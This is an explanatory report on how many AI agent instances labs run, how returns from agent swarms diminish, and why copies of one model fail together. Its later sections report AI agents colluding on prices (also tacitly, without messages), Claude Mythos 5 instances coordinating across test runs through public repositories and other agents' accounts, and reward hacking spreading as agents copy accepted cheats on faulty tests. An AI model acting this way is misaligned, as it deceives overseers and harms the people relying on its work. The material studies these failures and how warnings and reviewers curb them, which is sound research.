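Amodei's forecast of millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, is in the same range. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks the reader to imagine his "country of geniuses" as 50 million people. He does not explain how he reached that figure, but five million instances at ten times human speed would match it. He acknowledges that the physical world, or the software an instance works with, may slow it down. For example, if a garage takes two days to send an invoice, an AI agent handling the insurance claim has to wait as long as a human would, however fast it reads. It can handle other claims in the meantime if the insurer has set it up to do so.

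### How much agents work now

Measured use is far smaller. OpenAI says its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, summed across all agents and subagents working in parallel.

Running time is a poor measure of work done. At 35 tokens per second, an agent that wrote without pause for eight hours would produce about a million tokens. That is a day's work for four people if converted at the speed of human thought, but between an eighth of a day and a day and a quarter of one person's work if converted using METR's tasks. Real agents also pause while programs run. The figure of 3.1 therefore does not mean that agents did three times as much research as the people.

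OpenAI's staff use agents very unevenly. The median researcher used over $600 worth of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. ("Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and support staff.) OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the top 1% of daily users across the whole company ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

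People remain closely involved in the harder work. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding unclear outcomes. Success rates rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

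Meta's 85,000 employees used less, averaging about a million output tokens each per day, according to an Epoch AI estimate based on a report of the company's monthly total. One agent generating 35 tokens per second would produce roughly that many in a workday.

At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what this implies for a researcher's total output, which need not rise eightfold because coding is only part of the job. In every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents more than doubled that output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with that conclusion.

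### Why potential workers stay potential

Epoch AI guessed in October 2025 that the leading AI companies had about 10,000 employees combined. If they all used agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers did in August 2026, they would run 31,000 agent-workdays a day. Even if each agent-workday counted as four human workdays, that would equal the work of 124,000 people, under 2% of the 7 million workers that Epoch AI thought OpenAI alone could deploy.

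The shortfall in workers is mostly due to chips being used for other things. Across all companies, models processed about 5 billion tokens per second in early 2026, according to a count by the newsletter Exponential View that Epoch AI cites. If they read eight tokens for each one they wrote, as Epoch AI assumes for general use, they wrote about 560 million per second, which equals the output of 16 million instances at 35 tokens per second each. Much of this output is search summaries and chat replies, which occupy chips but don't replace a day of anyone's work.

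Many jobs are also still beyond the models. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, measures how often an agent's work is as good as that of the professional who was paid for the original. The best score was 2.5% when the test came out. In July 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Adding more instances does not by itself fix this, because if an agent cannot produce a usable building plan, its copies may all produce unusable ones too.

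Cost is a smaller obstacle for now. By Epoch AI's 2025 figures, GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. But prices may rise, because demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, faster than supply. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and roughly 14 million of them used AI daily in 2025. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate could run 14 million long-context instances at the end of that year, only enough to give each of these daily users one agent.

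While an agent needs someone to choose its task, correct it along the way and judge the result, the remaining limit is how many agents a company's staff can direct. If agents come to need less help, the number at work can rise much faster than any company could hire people, because the chips already exist. At OpenAI, agents' total running time was below the researchers' own working time before June 2026, and by mid-August it was three times as long.

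## What a crowd of copies can do that one cannot

Headcount estimates treat instances as separate workers, which works when their tasks are independent. The insurer can settle twice as many claims with twice as many instances because one burst pipe has nothing to do with the next. A single large problem doesn't get solved proportionally faster, because the instances have to coordinate. A thousand agents designing a new payment system together would have to split up the job, wait for each other's parts and make the parts fit, so they would need much more than a thousandth of the time that one agent takes.

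### Speed, number and quality

In the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many lesser minds and far outperforms existing minds and organisations across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, in the way people are smarter than other animals.

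Copying increases the number of AIs, so it leads most directly to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. He thought that collectives do best on problems that break easily into parts, which can be solved at the same time and checked separately. His examples include building a space shuttle and running a hamburger chain.

His definition of collective superintelligence is stricter than it looks. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, which no single person could do in a lifetime, but it doesn't qualify because the definition compares a system with existing organisations, including the manufacturer itself. Its advantage is also narrow, since 50,000 employees cannot jointly write a better novel than the best novelist among them.

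The scientific community comes closer, because it works in every field and has made discoveries that no individual could have made alone. But it is part of the present baseline, so it could count as superintelligent only by the standards of an earlier age. Bostrom similarly suggests that humanity's collective intelligence might approach superintelligence by Pleistocene standards, based only on the population having grown at least a thousandfold since then. He also imagines a "MegaEarth" with today's communications and a million times as many people. If one in every ten billion people is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

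Ten thousand copies of one average engineer would be fewer engineers than large technology companies already employ, and their training would be less varied. The copies would have the advantage of already knowing each other's methods. But MegaEarth's geniuses come from variation among people, and copies of an average engineer would include no one of Newton's ability. By Bostrom's definition, they would be a mid-sized engineering firm, perhaps an unusually well-run one. Whether ten million copies would be something more depends on how much each extra copy adds.

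### The returns formula

Economists have a standard way to describe how a team's output grows with its size. If N workers share a problem,

rate of progress = rate of one worker × N^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well the work can proceed in parallel. At λ = 1, a thousand workers progress a thousand times as fast as one, and at λ = 0 they are no faster than one. Economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, because it is lower when workers duplicate or obstruct each other's work.

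With a λ of 0.5, 1,000 agents work 1,000^0.5, or about 32, times as fast as one agent. With a λ of 0.7, they work about 126 times as fast. The crowd also uses more total labour than one agent would. At a λ of 0.5, it finishes 32 times sooner but uses 1,000 ÷ 32, or about 32, times as much labour.

| Agents | Speed at λ = 0.5 | Total work at λ = 0.5 | Speed at λ = 0.7 | Total work at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
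| 10 | 3.2× | 3.2× | 5× | 2× |
| 100 | 10× | 10× | 25× | 4× |
| 1,000 | 32× | 32× | 126× | 8× |
| 10,000 | 100× | 100× | 631× | 16× |

The estimated 7 million digital workers at OpenAI would be 140 times the staff of a firm with 50,000 engineers. If the copies were as good as the firm's engineers and both groups had the same λ, the formula implies that the copies would progress between 12 and 32 times as fast on a shared problem. That would be a formidable advantage, though smaller than the difference in headcount suggests.

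### Why the returns diminish

Some of the loss occurs because work has to happen in a certain order. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates a task as a graph of steps, where a step can start only after agents finish the steps it builds on. In the simplest version, a coordinator starts a new agent on a ready step whenever an existing agent runs out of ready steps.

Suppose the insurer's payment system takes 100 steps of an hour each, so one agent needs 100 hours. A hundred agents could finish in one hour if no step depended on another, but they would be no faster than one agent if every step depended on the one before. Most projects fall in between. If the longest chain of dependent steps is 20 steps long, the work takes at least 20 hours however many agents share it, so the crowd is at most five times as fast as one agent.

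The economist Phil Trammell objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the formula N^λ has no such ceiling. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell proposes instead that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. On this view, N^λ may fit well over a range of team sizes but not for larger teams.

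Copies can also waste effort by duplicating each other's work. Two factories that make the same robot produce twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that write the same paper add almost nothing to what one team would produce. Copies are prone to this because they tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins would have.

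A crowd can also help without any division of labour, by making many attempts at the same problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand make success nearly certain. Using the successful attempt requires a way to recognise it, which is easy for a program that must pass a test and hard for a business strategy. The attempts must also differ, because if all the copies overlook the same necessary step, they will all fail.

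### Ord's estimate for AI swarms

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated λ for a swarm in his post *Swarm Scaling*. A swarm is a group of agents that work at the same time and can exchange messages or files. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised and quoted the post in his newsletter (*Import AI 475*, October 2026).

Ord treats a swarm as an alternative to letting one agent think for longer, and compares how many tokens each needs to reach the same performance. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent, so each member wrote about half as many as the single agent did. Because the four write at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time. This twofold speed-up gives 4^λ = 2, so λ is about 0.5.

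According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that this is close to economists' estimates for human teams. In that range, running ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Ord had hoped for a lower value, which would make it less likely that AI systems doing AI research set off a runaway acceleration.

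The estimate has two limitations. It measures time in tokens, so it leaves out the time agents spend waiting for programs to run or for each other. It also relies on single agents that never wrote enough to fill their contexts. GPT-5.6 Sol can hold a million tokens, and an agent that exceeds that must replace its earlier work with a summary. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment that appears to be about this estimate, Ord guessed that a single agent would gain somewhat less from further thinking after that point, which might make large swarms competitive. He added that agents in a swarm have a similar handicap because they can read only summaries of each other's work.

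The estimate can also be used to compare a swarm with the other way to finish sooner, running one instance faster. On Dean's hypothetical cluster, an instance could run 30 times faster at roughly 15 times the cost per token. To match that speed-up at λ = 0.7, a company would need a swarm of about 130 agents using 4.3 times as many tokens as one agent, so the swarm would be cheaper. At λ = 0.5, it would need 900 agents and 30 times the tokens, so the faster instance would be cheaper. A company could also combine the two methods.

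### When one agent has the same budget

Many demonstrations of teamwork compare a team with a single agent that used much less compute. For example, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a 2025 result in which Anthropic's multi-agent research tool outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research ability. That figure alone does not show how much of the gain came from teamwork and how much from extra tokens.

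Researchers at Stanford University compared teams of AI agents with single agents given the same amount of computation. They tested four models from 2025 on two sets of reasoning problems, with five ways of organising a team, including chains of agents and debates. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the single agent nearly always did at least as well as the best team. The researchers attribute this to teams losing information each time one agent hands its work to another, whereas a single agent keeps its whole line of reasoning in one context.

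Teams did better than single agents when the researchers deliberately corrupted the input text. Language models find it harder to pick out what matters as their contexts fill up, and several agents that each read only a part could filter out the noise more effectively. Working in teams also helped weaker models more than stronger ones. The problems were all text-based reasoning, so the result may not carry over to agents that use tools for hours.

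*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these pointed to the right option when combined. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance, because their discussions led them to the option that the shared facts favoured. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

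Group size can also matter. In an experiment by NTT Research and Harvard University, each agent saw one part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. The game ended when at least 85% of the agents had agreed for three rounds in a row, or when they ran out of turns. The Croatian outlet Mreža reports in *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* ("Can there be too many AI agents?") that groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, and larger ones split into opposing camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. There is no reason to expect 16 to be the best size for other tasks.

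These experiments make teams look bad because the problems are small enough to fit in one context, so a single agent loses nothing by working alone. A crowd should do better on work too large for one context.

### Searching for software flaws

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post to a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

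For comparison, Anthropic also used its usual method, in which each agent searches an assigned section of code without communicating with the others. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

| Method | Tokens | Vulnerabilities | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating swarm, all code | 27 million | 266 | 9.9 |
| Coordinating swarm, core directories only | 27 million | roughly 133 | 4.9 |
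| Independent agents, core directories only | 6.5 million | 21 | 3.2 |

The swarm found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents while using about four times as many tokens, or about three times as many flaws per token. But the independent agents could search only the core directories of each project, while the swarm could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside those directories. Counting only flaws in the core code, the swarm found about one and a half times as many per token, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. That ratio slightly understates the swarm's efficiency in the core code, because it includes the tokens the swarm spent searching elsewhere.

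Most of the swarm's advantage therefore came from the freedom to choose where to look. Independent agents with the same freedom might also have found more, but without a forum they might all have searched the same promising places. Twelve flaws appeared on both lists, more than half of the independent agents' total, though Anthropic takes the small overlap as a sign that the methods complement each other.

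The agents in the swarm also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, so 27 million tokens had not exhausted the supply. Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to beat uncoordinated searching in future. The experiment does not yield a value of λ, because Anthropic did not vary the number of agents. The model mattered a great deal, however, as a swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 vulnerabilities.

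### Building one thing together

When agents build something together, one agent's mistake can spoil the work of many others, whereas an agent that misses a software flaw doesn't harm the other agents' searches. To test this, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build browser-based text fantasy games, one per swarm. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Some swarms were only told to form teams, others were given a list of teams to form, and the rest had one agent act as chief executive and assign the work.

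All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. Neither the assigned teams nor the chief executive made much difference. Anthropic concluded that its models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction.

An agent that wants to change the shared code submits a pull request, and the change takes effect when someone merges it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of requests that agents merged fell steeply as the swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents. At 80 agents, the two models opened 876 and 980 requests respectively but closed few of them, because changes conflicted and the agents that proposed them gave up.

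Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. A count of merged requests would have made them look like good collaborators even though their agents hardly worked together. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes.

Better organisation can change the result even when the model stays the same. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes AI programming software. Cursor had two versions of its swarm system rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. In both versions, "planner" agents divide the goal into smaller and smaller pieces and "worker" agents carry them out.

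With the model Grok 4.5, agents in the old system saved 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace. Most of that work was probably wasted. The agents ran into more than 70,000 conflicts, 7,771 of them in a single file that 1,173 agents had edited, and they built three separate versions of the component that handles database queries. Cursor stopped the run before its second hour of results. In the new system, agents had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and their database correctly answered 80% of the queries in a hidden test.

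The improvement came from ordinary management practices. Planners had to make sure that no two groups of workers were deciding the same question, and they recorded their decisions in shared documents. When two workers' changes conflicted, a neutral agent resolved the conflict. Across four combinations of models, the new system scored 73% to 85% after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one, and all four combinations eventually reached 100%.

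Lin suspects that a swarm mainly helps with memory. A single agent on a long project has to keep both the overall plan and the detail in one context, and it tends to lose track of one or the other. In the swarm, planners never see the detail and workers need only their own piece. The experiment compares two swarms, and Cursor did not formally grade single agents on the task, so it does not show by how much either swarm would beat one agent. It does show that λ is not fixed for a given model. A company can raise it, and get more work out of the same weights, by organising its agents better.

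### From ten agents to ten thousand

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with different numbers of agents and reported the results in the model's system card. According to Understanding AI, the largest gain came between one agent and ten, and further agents added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents far outperformed 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

We would expect this if extra agents mainly add speed. At Ord's values of λ, ten agents would need six to ten hours to match what 100 do in two. The difference still matters for supervision, because a supervisor has more time to step in during a ten-hour job than a two-hour one.

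OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used far more agents. About 10,000 of them worked in parallel for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years. One agent working alone might have needed less time than that. If λ was 0.5, the crowd was 100 times as fast as one agent, which would have needed about a year. If λ was 0.7, one agent would have needed a little over six years. Both figures extrapolate Ord's estimate well beyond the small swarms it came from.

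Noam Brown, who has led OpenAI's public explanations of this work, gave multi-agent methods less than 10% of the credit and said the main reason was a very powerful model. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried this because such runs are expensive. By the λ formula, a tenth as many agents would take three to five times as long, or about 12 to 18 days.

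Brown's split of the credit between the model and the swarm is hard to interpret because the contribution of each depends on the other. A weak model might never have solved the problem, however many copies ran, and a single copy of the strong model might have solved it given a year or more. Still, his remark is evidence against the idea that a crowd of mediocre minds produced the proof. In Bostrom's terms, the result depended mostly on the quality of each mind, and the number of minds shortened the wait.

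Brown also described how OpenAI made its models better at teamwork. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages and rewards for reaching goals together, which Brown called very difficult. Results from models without such training, possibly including those in the Stanford study, may therefore understate what newer swarms can do.

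A recent result suggests that teams can do more than save time. In a paper of 17 September 2026, researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley compared several kinds of team with single agents that had plenty of time and resources. The teams still scored higher on some benchmarks, and only a team reached the end of one task. Understanding AI cautions that the examples are few. The result fits Lin's explanation, because extra time does not help an agent that has lost track of its project.

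### Do the returns flatten?

In an October 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that people expect far too much from swarms of AI agents. He granted that more agents solve many problems faster, but argued that they add little ability to solve harder ones, and that even billions of copies of today's models would probably not make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

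Naam ranks the possible returns from adding agents, from best to worst. If output follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. An exponent of 0.2 requires 32 times as many, and 0.1 requires 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each tenfold increase in agents adds only the same amount, such as five points on a test. Worse still are curves on which each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Naam thinks the best evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic or worse returns.

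This can be consistent with Ord's power law, in which λ is 0.5 to 0.7, because Ord and Naam measure different things. Ord measures how much faster a swarm reaches a given result, and Naam measures how much higher it scores. Suppose a single agent gains five points on a test whenever it thinks ten times as long. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many agents are worth about three times as much thinking, which adds 2.5 points, and the next tenfold increase adds another 2.5. The score therefore grows logarithmically with the number of agents even though λ stays at 0.5. Only the worst of Naam's curves would show that λ falls as swarms grow, and only if the scores were not already close to the maximum.

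Naam's argument is stronger against forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI researchers build better AI researchers at an accelerating pace. He notes that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume in one model that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers (λ = 1). In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling the effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, an exponent of about 1.4. With Ord's values, doubling the number of researchers would make progress only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

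He also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This is weaker evidence about swarms than it looks, because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and a researcher may use tokens to write better code or analyse results more thoroughly without running more experiments.

The main reply to Naam is that speed can turn into capability, because a swarm that runs experiments on how to train AI can make the next model smarter, even though its own members don't improve. Understanding AI makes this argument, and adds that AI research resembles the tasks on which the Microsoft and Berkeley teams did best, which were long and let agents check their progress along the way. If so, λ for research might be higher than Ord's range. Brown was more cautious. He did not expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster any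 time soon, though he did not rule out a factor of three.

The reply works only where people or agents can divide the work and check the results. A thousand agents can test a thousand ways to speed up a piece of code because a timer can measure which is fastest. Making an enjoyable game is harder to divide this way because a player with taste has to judge each version. Even research with checkable results involves waiting. If a training run takes three weeks, more agents can start more runs, but none will finish sooner. Trammell calls this serial depth and expects only better technology, such as faster chips, to reduce it.

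Trammell also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than human ones, since new instances can start with the same weights and context and can share code and experiment logs directly. The number that can usefully work together could therefore jump sharply before reaching a new ceiling. Progress would then keep accelerating only if coordination methods improved fast enough to keep raising that ceiling.

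Trammell proposes to find the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

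## Why copies act alike and fail together

Trammell's hundred Einsteins would waste effort because they would all have the same idea. Such similarity is also a safety problem because the shared idea can be a bad one. If one of the insurer's agents accepts a forged invoice, hundreds of others may accept it too. This would be a correlated failure, in which many instances make the same mistake or engage in the same misconduct because they share weights and circumstances.

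### Three routes to joint action

Instances can act together because someone put them on a team, because they exchanged messages, or because each reached the same decision alone.

An assigned team is the easiest case for overseers because a person chose its goal and knows how many agents it has. OpenAI used such a team on the Navier–Stokes problem. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, puts the combined output of its 10,000 agents at 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each.

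Agents that nobody set up to work together can still influence each other through messages. One agent leaves a note in a shared folder or on a web page, and another reads it and changes its plans. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During cybersecurity tests, instances of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs and logged in with accounts that other agents had created.

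Agents can also reach the same decision without any contact. Two instances of the same model that read the same text compute the same probabilities for the next token. The server then draws each token partly at random, so their wording differs, but both tend toward the same decision. If a forged invoice fools one claims agent, it will probably fool another that has the same instructions and a similar file.

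People can also coordinate without talking, by choosing whatever stands out. Two people who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100 will often both say 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such choices focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models similar questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched each other at least as well as people did. Their advantage was clearest when the instructions were simply to pick an answer, with no mention of matching. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. More reasoning did not help the models coordinate, but using models from one family did, because their answers varied less.

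Training can strengthen the first two routes. OpenAI says it means to keep agents isolated in most training and testing, but it now lets them delegate work and exchange messages in a fraction of samples. CyberScoop quotes an OpenAI report on one internal model whose training was meant to improve both persistence and collaboration between agents. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes training models to serve as subagents helped make them defer to other agents.

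### The same choice, many times over

Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning they often do the same thing where people would do different things. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents came online at once and each needed a name for its branch of the code. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to make something impressive, over half started on one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have talked to each other.

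Unlike identical story titles, identical decisions about a shared resource can do harm. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic also put between three and eight agents in a pricing game. Each agent paid the same wholesale price for its goods and had the goal of maximising its own profit. Sellers of identical goods would normally undercut each other until the price was close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, so an overseer would have found no secret messages, but the agents still matched each other's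 prices to the penny by reading the public board where they listed them.

Acting alike does not always benefit the agents, as Anthropic found with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. A player who knew that the others were exact copies might cooperate, reasoning that they would all make the same choice. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

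All these agents had nearly identical contexts. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### What correlation does to the odds

Suppose that on any given day, each of the insurer's 1,000 agents has one chance in 1,000 of doing something seriously wrong, such as inventing a document to close a claim. If the agents misbehave independently, the chance of at least one case that day is

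1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

There will usually be one or two cases. The chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million, so the insurer can plan for small incidents that occur at a steady rate.

Now suppose the agents are perfectly correlated, so they all do the same thing. On 99.9% of days none of them misbehaves, and on the remaining 0.1% all 1,000 do. The average is still one case a day, but over a year the insurer has about a 31% chance of at least one day with 1,000 cases.

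Real systems lie between these extremes. For example, the agents might form ten groups of 100, with each group handling one type of claim under one set of instructions. If agents within each group always act alike and the groups are independent, the middle row gives the odds.

| How the agents behave | Chance of any misconduct in a day | Agents involved when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | usually 1 or 2 |
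| In ten groups of 100 | 1% | almost always 100 |
| All as one | 0.1% | 1,000 |

In the middle row, the correlation between two random agents is only about 0.1, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. A weak correlation is therefore enough to turn many small incidents into a few large ones.

Correlation also reduces what the insurer learns from a good record. A day without incident provides 1,000 separate pieces of evidence that the agents behave well if they are independent, but only one if they all act identically. In that case, the insurer would need about three years without incident to learn as much as it would from one such day with independent agents.

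### How closely the errors match

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation between instances of one model, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Ten instances answered questions that each had one right and one wrong option, and bet on their answers in a market. The correlation between two instances' errors was 0.70. The researchers converted this into the number of independent forecasters that would be worth as much as the group:

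effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

The formula gives about 1.4 for ten instances (10 ÷ 7.3) and also about 1.4 for a thousand, because its result can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Consistent with this, measured accuracy did not improve between five instances and 40. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single instance working alone.

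Preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people like, was part of the cause. In one family of models whose developer had released versions from before and after this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Training a model to please its users may therefore also make its instances more alike. Giving each instance a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

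Different models also make correlated errors, which limits the benefit of mixing them. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between instances of different small models, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors, measured by both size and direction, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Likely reasons include overlapping training text and similar methods of training on human feedback. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more when they are larger or come from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against judging a system's diversity by counting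 its providers or model families.

The same pattern appears in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues on twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five of these programs improved reliability less than half as much as a vote among five independent programs would have. The paper adds that a model tends to overlook the same security flaws it tends to write, so a monitor built from the model it watches would tend to miss that model's flaws.

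These studies measured honest errors, and mostly common ones. Begin and colleagues used questions designed around popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation. Serious misconduct is much rarer and may depend more on the details of each agent's situation, so a correlation of 0.7 for wrong answers does not imply a similar correlation for invented documents.

### How one cheat becomes many

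Agents that start out independent can also become correlated by watching each other. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid registered the hypotheses and the analysis before running each experiment.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automated tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent could still cheat, for instance by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws is called reward hacking.

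Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's programs, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that had no teammates but were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

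Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents that found an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models reacted the same way. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

By a rough calculation, if each agent in a team of 16 has a 7% chance of cheating alone, there is a 69% chance that at least one will cheat, and the average number of cheaters is about one. If the automatic test accepts that first cheat and the other agents see it, about 15 of the 16 will cheat in the next round. A larger team is more likely to contain a first cheater and has more members to copy it.

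Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection against copying. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 still cheated, although nearly all the cheats were labeled as rejected. One explanation is that the record gives agents both permission and a working method, and a rejection removes only the permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut the copying from 96% to 68%.

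Warnings from other agents worked better, provided they came early. When a cheat was unlabelled, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating to 20%. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after the same message. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

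Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end where they posted warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

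Whether a model copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the Opus 5.5 result can't be assumed to hold for Claude models in general.

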